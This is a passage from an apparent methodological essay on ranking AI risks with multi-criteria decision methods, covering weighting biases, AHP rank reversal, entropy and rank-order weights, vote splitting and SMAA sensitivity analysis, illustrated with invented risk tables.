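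People who don't adjust their weights when the range of options changes can be reasonable. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, concluded that people already have plausible ranges in mind and won't change their weights because of what look like spurious changes to the options. Monat describes supporting work by Beattie and Baron, who found that ranges made no difference in five of six experiments. The exception used artificial scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, so they had only the stated range to go by. An expert with a settled idea of how bad AI risks can get might likewise see no reason to change their weights when one risk is removed from the list.

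If an expert bases weights on an intuitive range, the analyst needs to know what that range was, and two experts may have had different ones in mind. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights based on a stated range.

Monat proposes that people set the ends of each scale from their own experience, such as the best and worst car prices they can imagine paying, rather than from the options being compared. They then state how important each criterion is in general. Monat tried this with 42 students and staff at an American university. The method gave all of them a sensible order for three cars, while swing weights led six of them to prefer the cheapest car to one that cost $100 more and was slightly better or equal on everything else. Two thirds preferred stating importance to rating swings. However, the comparison favours Monat's method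 because the examples paired an important criterion with a tiny range. Monat also decided in advance which order was correct, although somebody could sensibly choose to save the $100.

Fixed scales suit AI risks because rubrics like the one in the Delphi study already define their levels. Experts could rate the swing from level 1 to level 5, and their weights would not need to change whenever a risk was added or removed. If the weighting question and the scale use the same two endpoints, combining fixed scales with swing weights does not count the range twice, as Monat worries it does. The endpoints must be definite, but the Delphi study's top level has no ceiling, so one expert might rate a swing to a million deaths and another a swing to human extinction.

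### Different methods give the same person different weights

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, ran an internet experiment with 407 people, most of them students. Each participant named three jobs they might take and two to five criteria for judging them, then weighted the criteria by five methods in random order. The methods were direct rating, swing weighting, trade-offs, one of four versions of AHP, and SMART, which gives the least important criterion 10 points and rates the others upwards from there.

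All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants and gave the same full order for 56%. This level of agreement is not very reassuring, since there were only three jobs to rank.

The weights themselves differed much more. On AHP's usual scale from 1 to 9, participants on average gave their most important criterion nearly four times the weight of the second. With the other four methods, the same people gave ratios between about 1.2 and 1.7. Other participants used a version of AHP that kept the verbal phrases but assigned smaller numbers to most of them, so that "strongly more important" meant 2.33 instead of 5. Their average ratio was between 2.2 and 2.4.

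Participants chose only slightly stronger phrases when the numbers attached to the phrases shrank, although they should have chosen much stronger ones if they had been thinking in ratios. The share of "strongly more important" answers fell from 22% to 18%, and the share of "very strongly more important" answers rose from 13% to 19%. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may know the order of their criteria and then take convenient numbers from whatever form they are given. A weight of 0.637 from an AHP matrix is therefore much less precise than its three decimal places imply.

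Converting verbal judgments into numbers also complicates comparisons between methods. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, 146 students weighted criteria for choosing a form of transport. AHP and the best-worst method biased the weights towards equality less than SMART, swing weighting or dividing up points did. This may not be an advantage, because a scale that turns "strongly" into 5 would spread the weights out whether or not the students' preferences were that strong.

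Asking participants which result they prefer doesn't settle which method gives better weights, because those in the internet experiment were about equally satisfied with the scores from every method. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, go further, saying that when two methods disagree, nobody can know which weights better reflect a person's true opinions.

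Job choices are also easier than most questions about AI risk. In a closer parallel, von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding asked 200 people to weight criteria for nuclear waste sites by four methods. One was pricing out, in which people put a money value on changes in each criterion. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that the pricing-out weights did not correlate with those from any other method. An expert on AI risk could likewise give privacy one weight when rating swings and a very different one when naming a price.

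### Splitting a criterion

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the criteria. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives, described with three to six criteria in all. Under several methods, objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect was somewhat smaller when they derived the weights from overall judgments. They think spelling something out makes it more noticeable and easier to call to mind.

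Splitting a criterion can change the ranking in the invented table. Suppose an analyst who uses equal weights replaces likelihood with two criteria, the chance that a harm begins and the chance that nobody stops it, and gives both the old likelihood score. Likelihood's share of the total weight rises from a fifth to a third. Fraud, previously second, now ties with privacy at 3.67. Splitting severity into physical, financial and political harm would favor weapons in the same way.

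Warning people about the effect isn't enough to prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite this study as one of two in which the bias appeared even though participants were instructed to avoid it. Some of the students treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to minimise the bias instead of reporting what they valued.

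The effect on individuals is less regular than these results suggest. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that splitting a criterion can lower its weight as well as raise it. Group averages hide this because they drift towards equal weights, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998). If three criteria average about a third each, and splitting one of them produces four that average about a quarter each, the split criterion's average share rises from about a third to about a half, even if few individuals changed their weights by that much.

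An analyst can try to prevent splitting effects by asking people to weight broad groups of criteria before they see the parts. But people tend to avoid giving groups very high or very low weights, which creates the opposite distortion. If experts gave half the weight to "harm", covering severity, irreversibility and breadth, and half to likelihood, the three parts of harm would average about 0.17 each, while likelihood would get 0.5. Marttunen and colleagues found signs that uneven groups like these affected the weights in 61 real environmental and energy projects. Weighting the criteria both ways and asking experts to explain any large difference would take more work, but it would at least show how much the grouping matters.

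A more ambitious remedy is to correct the weights afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a model for this, based on the conjecture that people start with equal weights within each group and adjust them too little. The correction depends on that conjecture being right, and Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of a pull towards equal weights in their real projects.

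### Doing without stated weights

Since stated weights depend so much on how they are elicited, some analysts avoid asking for them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the classic defence of equal weights in 1979, in the context of prediction problems such as forecasting graduate students' performance from their test scores and grades. Once the inputs were on a common scale and coded so that higher values indicated better outcomes, equal weights predicted about as well as statistically optimal ones, and better than experts' overall judgments.

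His argument is hard to transfer to AI risks. Researchers can check a forecast of grades against the actual grades, but nobody can observe whether severity deserved a weight of 0.2. Equal weights also do well partly because useful predictors tend to rise and fall together, so changing the weights hardly changes the ranking. In the invented table, severity and likelihood have a correlation of −0.95, so their relative weights matter a great deal.

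Even with equal weights, the ranking also depends on how the criteria are scaled. With the original scores on five criteria, the order is privacy, fraud, overreliance, weapons. If the analyst first rescales every criterion to run from 0 to 1, overreliance rises to second, and fraud and weapons tie for last. Breadth scores range only from 3 to 4 in the table, so rescaling makes one point of breadth count as much as three points of severity.

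Rank-order weights ask experts only to put the criteria in order. In the common centroid version, the criterion in place i out of n gets

wᵢ = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

For three criteria, rank-order weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, the average of all the sets of weights that fit the stated order. If people's numbers mostly express an order, as the internet experiment suggests, asking only for the order loses little. In that experiment, rank-order weights gave the same first choice as each of the direct, SMART, swing and trade-off methods for 76% to 78% of participants.

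Splitting a criterion distorts weights calculated from an expert's ranking of the criteria, even if the expert is perfectly consistent. Suppose an expert's true weights are 0.6 for severity and 0.4 for likelihood. The rank-order centroid formula uses only their order and assigns 0.75 and 0.25. If the analyst splits severity into two equal parts, each with a true weight of 0.3, likelihood ranks first and gets 0.61. The two parts of severity together get 0.39, about half of what severity had before, although the expert's opinion hasn't changed.

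Entropy weights dispense with experts' opinions about the criteria altogether. The method comes from information theory and calculates each weight from the scores. For one criterion on which m risks score x₁ to xₘ, the analyst computes

pᵢ = xᵢ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ)

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ) ÷ ln m

A criterion's entropy is 1 if every risk has the same score on it, and lower if the scores are uneven. The criterion's weight is 1 minus its entropy, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. The next table compares the three approaches, assuming the expert ranks the criteria in the order shown.

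| Criterion (invented table) | Equal | Rank order | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Irreversibility | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Breadth | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Tractability | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Risk in first place | Privacy (3.60) | Weapons (3.63) | Fraud (3.91) |

Entropy weighting gives the most weight to tractability, which the expert ranked last. It does so only because the tractability scores are uneven, ranging from 1 to 5. If the experts raised the tractability score for weapons from 1 to 3, tractability's weight would fall from 0.32 to 0.10, even though no one had changed their mind about how much tractability matters.

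Entropy weights can show which criteria separate the risks, but an organisation shouldn't use them to decide which criteria deserve priority, because they are calculated only from the scores. Swing weighting also gives more weight to a criterion with a wider range, but it combines that range with a judgment of what each step is worth. When the analyst applies entropy weights to the original scores, the spread also counts twice, because widely spread scores already move the totals more. Entropy weighting does have the advantages that it takes little effort, is repeatable and avoids the biases described above. It also does no harm by giving zero weight to a criterion on which all the risks tie, since that criterion cannot affect the order.

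### Whose weights count

In AI studies, one panel often supplies both the scores and the weights, as in the ranking of language models by Aksoy and colleagues.

The case for leaving weights to experts is that setting them well takes knowledge. People who have never seen the effects of a large data breach will struggle to judge how much worse a severe one is than a minor one. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness those emissions caused. A public panel might similarly overrate "lack of transparency", which matters largely because it allows other harms. Some weights are also mostly factual, such as those that Bitton and colleagues took from security specialists.

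The opposing view is that most weights in a risk ranking express values. Knowing how language models work does not give someone special authority on how much privacy people should give up to reduce fraud. Experts may also have a stake in the outcome of an analysis, as *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) warns. An employee of an AI company might prefer a ranking that puts misuse by outsiders above competition between companies, and might sincerely believe in the weights that produce it. In the Delphi study, researchers and expert testers, rather than the people most exposed to the risks, settled the rubric's trade-offs.

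Environmental planners have often sought weights from people other than experts. Of the 61 projects that Marttunen and colleagues examined, 33 used weights from stakeholders, 17 from experts and three from policy makers or other decision makers. In six more, the researchers set the weights themselves, using sources such as public surveys. The categories overlap, since an expert can also be a stakeholder.

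Marttunen and colleagues also describe a proposal by Reichert and others that experts assess technical details and stakeholders or the public weigh the main social trade-offs. For AI, engineers could judge how far data access and model access each help an attacker, and a public panel could weigh deaths against financial losses and damage to democracy. But people without technical training may not grasp everything a broad heading covers. Swing questions with concrete levels would help, because "from one death to a thousand" is easier to judge than "physical harm".

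Dividing the work also makes disagreements easier to interpret. Suppose a group of bank customers accepts the experts' scores in the invented table but rates the swings 40 for severity, 100 for likelihood and 60 for irreversibility, which gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Privacy then comes first with 0.64, and fraud ties with weapons at 0.50. Since both groups used the same scores, the new order comes only from their different weights. If each group had also supplied its own scores, a reader couldn't easily tell whether they disagreed about values or about facts.

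Averaging the two groups' weights would hide this difference, just as averaging hides differences between individual experts. Twenty of the 61 projects published weights averaged over all participants. Another 27 published separate averages for each group or for clusters of people with similar views, so readers could see where the groups differed.

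## Whether adding or splitting a risk may change the order of the others

Lists of AI risks keep changing, as people add new kinds of attack or split an entry such as "weapons and cyberattacks" in two. For *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, Srdjevic asked ChatGPT for ten challenges but gave his respondents only six to compare. Under several of the methods described so far, such choices may reverse the order of two risks that stay on the list, such as fraud and loss of privacy. Most people would expect those two to keep their order, because the choices don't alter how dangerous one is compared with the other.

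Decision theorists call it a rank reversal when adding or removing one item changes the order of two others. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is present. A weighted score on a fixed scale always satisfies the principle, because each risk's total depends only on its own scores and the weights. Reversals are possible when a method scores risks relative to one another, as AHP does when experts compare them in pairs.

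### Belton and Gear's example

The classic case, from Belton and Gear's *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983), has three items, three equally weighted criteria and perfectly consistent judgments. The table keeps their ratios, but the AI risk labels are invented. A 9 next to a 1 means experts judged one risk nine times as severe, likely or broad as the other.

| Risk (invented labels) | Severity | Likelihood | Breadth | Total, three risks | Total with the copy |
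|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Weapons | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Faulty AI toys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of weapons | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

With three risks on the list, weapons narrowly leads fraud. Adding an exact copy of weapons under another name puts fraud ahead by 0.08, although no expert has changed a judgment. Such duplication could easily happen with AI risks, since categories such as "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities" overlap.

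The order changes because AHP's original form, now called the distributive mode, makes the criteria comparable by dividing each score by the sum of all the scores on that criterion. The copy raises the sum for severity from 11 to 20, but the sum for likelihood only from 11 to 12, because weapons attacks are unlikely. Weapons' lead over fraud on severity therefore shrinks from 0.73 (8/11) to 0.40 (8/20), while fraud's lead on likelihood shrinks only from 0.73 to 0.67. Weapons also leads on breadth, but only by 0.06 before the copy and 0.04 after it, which is much too little to make up the difference.

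The copy effectively reduces the weight of severity, because it adds more to the sum for severity than to the sum for any other criterion. An organisation that listed several versions of the same catastrophe would therefore make catastrophe count for less in its ranking.

An analyst could compensate by changing the weights whenever the list changes. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, a review of 130 papers, describe referenced AHP, a version that does this. If each criterion's weight grows in proportion to its sum, and the weights are then rescaled to total 1, severity gets 0.41, breadth 0.34 and likelihood 0.25, and weapons leads again, by 0.32 to 0.31.

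### How often it happens

Belton and Gear chose their numbers to produce a reversal. *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, by Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella, estimates how common reversals are in random problems. They generated 100,000 problems with four items and five criteria, removed one item from each, and checked whether the other three kept their order. When the criteria had equal or nearly equal weights, about 23% of the rankings changed. The rate fell as the weight was concentrated on fewer criteria, and a single criterion with consistent judgments can't produce a reversal.

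Random problems contain many near-ties, so the ranking of a real list with clear gaps between its risks should be more stable. However, Aires and Ferreira cite simulations by Zanakis and colleagues in which reversals became more common as the number of items grew, and lists of AI risks often have far more than four entries.

Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argues that examples like Belton and Gear's prove nothing, because AHP's priorities are only estimates. He gives a case in which four items have true weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. An expert who knows the true ratios but has to round them to Saaty's scale produces perfectly consistent judgments, yet the first three items come out tied at 0.286. If rounding alone can erase a lead of 0.10, weapons' original lead of 0.02 means very little. But uncertainty about the inputs doesn't explain why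 the copy moved the gap between weapons and fraud by almost 0.10, because that change involved no rounding or error of judgment.

Inconsistent judgments can also cause reversals, even with one criterion. Srdjevic's respondents used no criteria, so Belton and Gear's mechanism could not have affected their rankings. But most of them contradicted themselves to some degree, so adding a seventh challenge might still have changed the order of the other six.

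An analyst can also reverse a ranking without changing the list of items, by changing the number that stands for "more important." NASA had astronauts compare 20 features of a planned lunar station and say only which of each pair mattered more, and then counted every "more important" as a 2. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, recalculated the weights for six of the features. Trash removal ranked above a room table when "more important" counted as 2, but below the table when it counted as 6. The weights they report for the second case imply a consistency ratio of about 0.6, so those judgments would have failed Saaty's check. Mazurek and Calvo also prove that this kind of reversal can't occur if the analyst derives the weights from row products instead of the eigenvector.

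### Dividing by the best score

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the highest score on its criterion instead of by the sum. AHP users now call a calculation of this kind the ideal mode. Weapons then scores 1 on severity, 1/9 on likelihood and 1 on breadth, for an average of 0.70. Fraud scores 1/9, 1 and 8/9, for an average of 0.67. Adding copies of weapons doesn't change either average, because the highest score on each criterion stays the same.

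The order can still change if a new risk sets a new maximum. Suppose someone adds loss of control over an AI system, which experts judge to be twice as severe as weapons, equally unlikely and equally broad. Weapons' severity score falls from 1 to 0.5, and its total falls to 0.54. Fraud's severity score was already low, so its total falls only to 0.65. Loss of control comes first with 0.70, and adding it has moved fraud ahead of weapons. This kind of reversal is worrying for AI because the likeliest additions to a list include risks more severe than any already on it.

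Saaty and colleagues' remedy is to keep the maximum from the original list and let later entries exceed it. Loss of control then scores 2 on severity and 1.04 in total, while weapons stays at 0.70 and fraud at 0.67. *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings* adds the condition that the original standard must be retained. If an editor later deleted weapons from the list, the analyst would still have to keep its severity as the unit for everything else. A written rubric is a simpler solution, because its levels don't change when the entries do.

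Multiplying the scores is another way to prevent reversals. With equal weights, fraud's product is 1 × 9 × 8 = 72 and weapons' is 9 × 1 × 9 = 81. Dividing a column by its sum or its maximum changes both products by the same factor, so weapons stays ahead whatever other risks are on the list. Fedrizzi and colleagues credit Barzilai and Golany with the general proof.

If one risk scores higher than another on every criterion, multiplying the scores always gives it the higher product. Saaty and colleagues call multiplication absurd because a small score raised to a small power can exceed a larger score raised to a larger power. For example, 0.5 to the power 0.2 is 0.87, while 0.6 to the power 0.8 is 0.66. But this objection compares individual factors, and risks are ranked by their whole products.

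Their other objection is stronger. When the criteria are amounts in the same unit, only addition gives the right answer. If one risk would cost victims $1 billion and taxpayers $9 billion, and another would cost each group $4 billion, the first is worse by $2 billion, but multiplying ranks it lower, at 9 against 16. An analyst should therefore multiply only if the criteria combine that way, as likelihood and severity do, and not just to keep the order stable.

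### Dyer's criticism

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) went further than Belton and Gear by arguing that the rankings AHP produces are arbitrary. If so, the ranking before the copy was added would be no more trustworthy than the one after it. He traced the problem to the assumption that people can set the weights of the criteria without considering the items below them in the hierarchy.

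Suppose an expert says that severity and likelihood are equally important. In the distributive mode, this means that the combined severity of all the listed risks should count as much as their combined likelihood. Few experts have those totals in mind when they answer, or could say what they are. Adding a copy of a risk only exposes the problem, because it changes the totals while the expert's answer stays the same. Swing weighting is meant to solve this problem. According to Aires and Ferreira, Dyer proposed a similar solution, in which the weights and the scores should refer to the same range of values.

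The ideal mode only partly answers his objection. It gives the weights a clearer meaning, since equal weights now mean that the severity of the most severe risk on the list counts as much as the likelihood of the most likely one. But an expert can make that comparison only if the questionnaire names the two risks, which it doesn't do if it asks only which criterion is "more important".

### Whether a reversal can be legitimate

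Saaty and his colleagues considered some rank reversals legitimate. Saaty and Vargas (1984) replied to Belton and Gear's article soon after it appeared, in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*. According to Mazurek and Calvo's summary, they argued that new options can legitimately change the context of a decision.

Saaty and colleagues give the example of a woman choosing between two hats. She slightly prefers one, but when the shop assistant finds another identical to it, she buys the hat she liked less because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. Her choice is sensible even though it breaks the principle of independence. On this view, the distributive mode suits decisions where it matters that the chosen item is unique, and the ideal mode suits the rest.

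The other justification is scarcity, which methods that rate one option at a time struggle to handle, according to Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. Comparion's *Ideal and Distributive Synthesis*, a help page for AHP software, gives an example from Forman and Gass. A new country divides its gold among groups according to their population and economic potential, then discovers that it has overlooked a small group with great potential. The gold for that group has to come from the others, and those that owed their shares to economic potential may lose the most, so two of the original groups could change places.

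Neither argument applies well to a ranking of dangers. The hat loses some of its appeal when another like it turns up, because the buyer wanted it partly for its rarity, but a bioweapon doesn't become less deadly because a second one exists. Whether the new entry is a separate danger or only another name for the old one, the old danger is as bad as it was before, so there is no reason to rank fraud higher.

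A new risk can affect an old one. For example, fraud would become less likely if criminals gave it up for something more profitable. The experts should then lower their score for fraud's likelihood, which would lower its rank under any sensible method, so they don't need a formula that changes the order when their judgments stay the same.

Scarcity is more relevant, because the money for reducing risks is limited and a new entry may have to take its share from the others. But even then, AHP totals are a poor basis for a budget. If an agency divided its money in proportion to the distributive totals, weapons would get 47% before the copy was added, and weapons and its copy would get 58% together afterwards. In the ideal mode, with the totals rescaled to sum to 1, the share would rise from 48% to 64%. The ideal mode protects the order of the list but makes the budget problem worse, and a department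 could get more money by listing its preferred risk twice. A separate list of actions avoids this, because listing a risk twice doesn't increase the harm that an action prevents.

*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* calls rank reversal undesirable but says that it doesn't in itself invalidate the method, and that users need to identify the situations the method suits. For AI risks, this suggests using either the ideal mode with fixed standards or Saaty's own version in which experts compare grades rather than risks.

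### The same problem outside AHP

AHP attracted most of the criticism, and 99 of the 130 papers that Aires and Ferreira reviewed concern it. But any method whose scale depends on the listed risks can reverse the order of two risks when the list changes. Two common examples are TOPSIS, when the analyst takes its best and worst values from the listed risks, and an additive score in which each criterion is rescaled from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest.

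The next table applies both to the invented table of four risks, with equal weights on all five criteria. It then adds faulty AI toys, which score 2 for severity, 1 for likelihood, 2 for irreversibility, 1 for breadth and 1 for tractability. No other risk scores lower on anything. (The TOPSIS distances use the stretched scores.)

| Risk (invented scores) | Stretched score, four risks | With toys | TOPSIS closeness, four risks | With toys |
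|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Overreliance | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Fraud | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.449 | 0.518 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.449 | 0.518 |
| Faulty AI toys | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding toys moves overreliance from second place to fourth under both methods, even though toys come last with a score of zero. Without toys, the breadth ratings ran from 3 to 4, so fraud and weapons each scored 0 on breadth and overreliance scored 1. Toys extend the range down to 1, which raises fraud and weapons to 0.67 and removes most of overreliance's advantage. An editor who added a trivial entry for completeness would have no reason to expect this.

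Fuzzy numbers don't prevent these changes in order either. Aires and Ferreira describe a study of supplier selection in which adding an option changed the order of the others under fuzzy AHP but not under fuzzy TOPSIS. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance does prevent them. If 0 always means level 1 of the rubric and 1 always means level 5, the order of the four risks is privacy, fraud, overreliance, weapons, with or without the toys.

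Adding a risk also doesn't change the order of the others when they are ranked by direct estimates of harm, since an expected loss of $3.2 billion from privacy violations doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Splitting a risk can still change which entry comes first, because a true split, unlike a copy, divides the harm between the new entries. In the earlier invented forecasts, weapons and cyberattacks had an expected loss of $10.1 billion, well ahead of privacy. If an editor divided that entry into four equal parts, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons, attacks on power grids and attacks on banks, each would have an expected loss of about $2.5 billion and privacy would come first. Privacy, fraud and overreliance would keep their order, but a reader who looked only at the top entry would reach a different conclusion.

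A risk's rank depends on how finely the list divides risks, and no formula can fix this. Broad categories tend to rank high simply because they contain more. An organisation can reduce the effect by grouping its entries and publishing the total for each group as well as for each entry, provided that no harm appears under two headings.

### Splitting the vote

Surveys that ask experts to name their top concerns have a similar weakness. Comparion gives the example of an independent candidate who takes more votes from one leading candidate than from the other and changes which of them wins. An election forecast should reflect that reversal, because each voter really has only one vote. A survey of risks also limits how many an expert can name, but adding a risk to the list doesn't make the others less serious.

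Suppose 100 experts each choose three risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, listed as one entry, get 60 votes, fraud gets 45 and privacy gets 40. An editor then splits weapons and cyberattacks into two entries. If the 60 experts still use only one choice on the pair and divide evenly, each new entry gets 30 votes and ranks below privacy. If they choose both, each entry gets 60 votes, but each of these experts must give up another choice. If 20 of them drop fraud and none drop privacy, fraud falls to 25 votes and ranks below privacy. Splitting a risk can therefore make it look smaller or larger, and can also reverse the order of two risks that the editor did not change.

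This may have affected the top-three question in the Delphi study, although that is an inference from the published shares, not a finding of the study. If weapons and cyberattacks had shared one entry with dangerous capabilities, between 26.8% and 48.4% of the experts would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both. The combined entry would have come first either way, but perhaps by a much wider margin.

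The effect on second place is less certain. Power centralisation came second, narrowly ahead of "disinformation and influence" and "loss of consensus reality". These two are closely related, since disinformation is one way for a society to lose its agreement on basic facts. Merging them would have left experts who chose both with a spare choice. The merged risk would have overtaken power centralisation unless nearly everyone who chose one also chose the other, or many of those with a spare choice gave it to power centralisation. Anyone with the individual answers could count how many experts chose both, but could not tell how they would have used the spare choice.

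A survey can avoid most of this by letting experts name every risk that passes a stated test, such as "deserves more funding than it gets now". A vote for one risk then doesn't use up a vote for another, so adding an entry doesn't change the other counts. The drawbacks are that some experts will name two risks and others twenty, and that experts no longer have to choose between risks.

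## How far the ranking moves, and whether to publish a single list

The order of a list of AI risks can depend as much on the weights, the formula and the people on the panel as on how an editor divides the entries. An organisation should find out how far the order moves under other reasonable choices before it publishes a list. The weights are the easiest choice to test first, because an analyst can try all of them without asking the experts anything new.

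### Trying every weight

Suppose an organisation ranks the four risks in the invented table by severity and likelihood alone. If severity's weight is w, likelihood's is 1 − w, and the additive scores are:

- fraud: 2w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 3w
- loss of privacy: 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w
- overreliance: 2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 2w
- weapons and cyberattacks: 5w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 4w

Fraud and privacy tie when w is 0.5, and privacy and weapons tie when it is 0.6. The full order changes three times as severity's weight rises from 0 to 1.

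| Severity's weight | Order of the invented risks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Fraud, privacy, overreliance, weapons |
| 0.50 to 0.57 | Privacy, fraud, weapons, overreliance |
| 0.57 to 0.60 | Privacy, weapons, fraud, overreliance |
| Above 0.60 | Weapons, privacy, fraud, overreliance |

Disagreements about weights matter when they change the ranking. Two experts who give severity weights of 0.2 and 0.4 get the same list, so they don't need to settle their difference. The gap between 0.45 and 0.65 is the same size, but weapons ranks last at one weight and first at the other.

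### Counting the weights that favour each risk

With more criteria, there are too many weights for a simple sweep. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced a method for this, now usually called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. The analyst works out which weights would put each option first, instead of asking decision makers for weights. A computer usually does this by drawing thousands of sets of weights at random and ranking the options with each set.

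The method gives three results for each option. The acceptability index is the share of all possible weights that put the option first. The central weight vector is the average of the weights that put it first, and represents the typical view of someone who would choose that option. The confidence factor is the probability that the option comes first under its central weights, allowing for errors in the scores. It shows whether the scores are accurate enough to support the choice.

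*SMAA-2* extended the method from first place to every rank. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the two-criterion example gives these results:

| Risk (invented scores) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Severity's central weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | 7% | 43% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Loss of privacy | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 40% | 3% | 7% | 50% | 0.80 |
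| Overreliance | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | none |

Privacy seldom comes first but never falls below second. Weapons is usually either first or last, so its average rank would be misleading. Privacy's confidence factor would also be low, because at its central weight privacy leads fraud by only 0.10, and an error of one level in a severity score would change a total by 0.55.

An acceptability percentage is the share of possible weight sets that rank a risk first, not the probability that the risk really is the worst. It depends on the assumption that all weights are equally probable. If everyone agreed that severity deserves a weight of at least 0.4, weapons would come first in 67% of the remaining weight sets, and fraud and privacy in 17% each. The percentages also depend on which criteria are included. With all five criteria from the invented table and every set of weights equally probable,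 privacy comes first in 42% of cases, fraud in 36% and weapons in 22%.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) is most useful when people can't or won't state their weights. Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen, in *Locating a waste treatment facility by using stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, used it to help choose a site near Lappeenranta, Finland, with no information about preferences and only ordinal measurements. Many rankings of AI risks start with similarly limited information. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, which reviews the method for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines, finds the results simple to interpret but says producing them takes more mathematical and computing knowledge.

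### Dominance in the invented table

Some pairs of risks keep the same order under any set of positive weights. Privacy scores 3, 4, 4, 4 and 3 on the five criteria, and overreliance scores 2, 4, 3, 4 and 3. Privacy is higher on severity and irreversibility and equal on the rest, so it dominates overreliance and always ranks above it.

No other pair in the table is settled this way. Fraud dominates overreliance on severity and likelihood alone, but overreliance is harder to undo and affects more people, so neither dominates once those criteria are included.

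Adding criteria can reduce the number of settled pairs, and can increase it only by breaking a tie. If five criteria were unrelated and had no ties, one risk would dominate the other in one pair out of 16. On a list of 24 risks, that would settle about 17 of the 276 pairs, and the organisation's weights would decide the rest. Unless the criteria tend to agree, a published ranking of that length therefore mostly reflects those weights.

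### Narrow tests

Published sensitivity analyses often test only small changes to the weights. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which compares industries rather than risks, drew 10,000 sets of weights, with no weight more than 0.05 from its original value. The five industries in the test moved an average of 0.19 places. The study concludes that the data, rather than the choice of weights within reasonable bounds, determine the order.

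The result of a test like this depends on the starting weights. In the two-criterion example, varying severity's weight by 0.05 around 0.3 would never change the order, but varying it by the same amount around 0.6 would put privacy first half the time and weapons first half the time. Testing such a narrow range is reasonable if everyone accepts weights close to the original ones, but it can't show that the ranking would stay the same if people seriously disagreed about values.

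Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) ran both a narrow and a wide test in *AI Harmonics*. They used 816 annotations of recorded incidents to rank nine kinds of AI harm by who had suffered them. They first ordered nine groups of people by the severity of harm to them, from artists (least severe) to the general public (most severe). A kind of harm scored higher if its victims were mostly in groups near the top of that order. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

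In the narrow test, the researchers made one, two or five random swaps of neighbouring groups. They compared the resulting rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlations were between 0.97 and 1.00, but five such swaps can reverse at most five of the 36 pairs that nine groups form.

The wide test allowed any order of the groups, and the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Many of those orders would be hard to defend, so the range exaggerates the real uncertainty. Still, someone who thought harm to workers mattered more than harm to governments would want to see results for orders between these extremes.

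Vei and colleagues present their score as needing only an order of severity, with no numbers. But their formula computes a rescaled average of the groups' ranks, which treats the nine groups as evenly spaced. Neither test varied that spacing.

### Different formulas, same judgments

Researchers also test rankings by putting the same judgments through a second formula. One common choice is VIKOR, a compromise-ranking method whose name is a Serbian abbreviation. For each risk, it measures how far every score falls short of the highest score on that criterion, as a share of the criterion's range, and multiplies the shortfall by the criterion's weight. S is the sum of the weighted shortfalls and R is the largest of them. The final score is

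Q = v × (rescaled S) + (1 − v) × (rescaled R)

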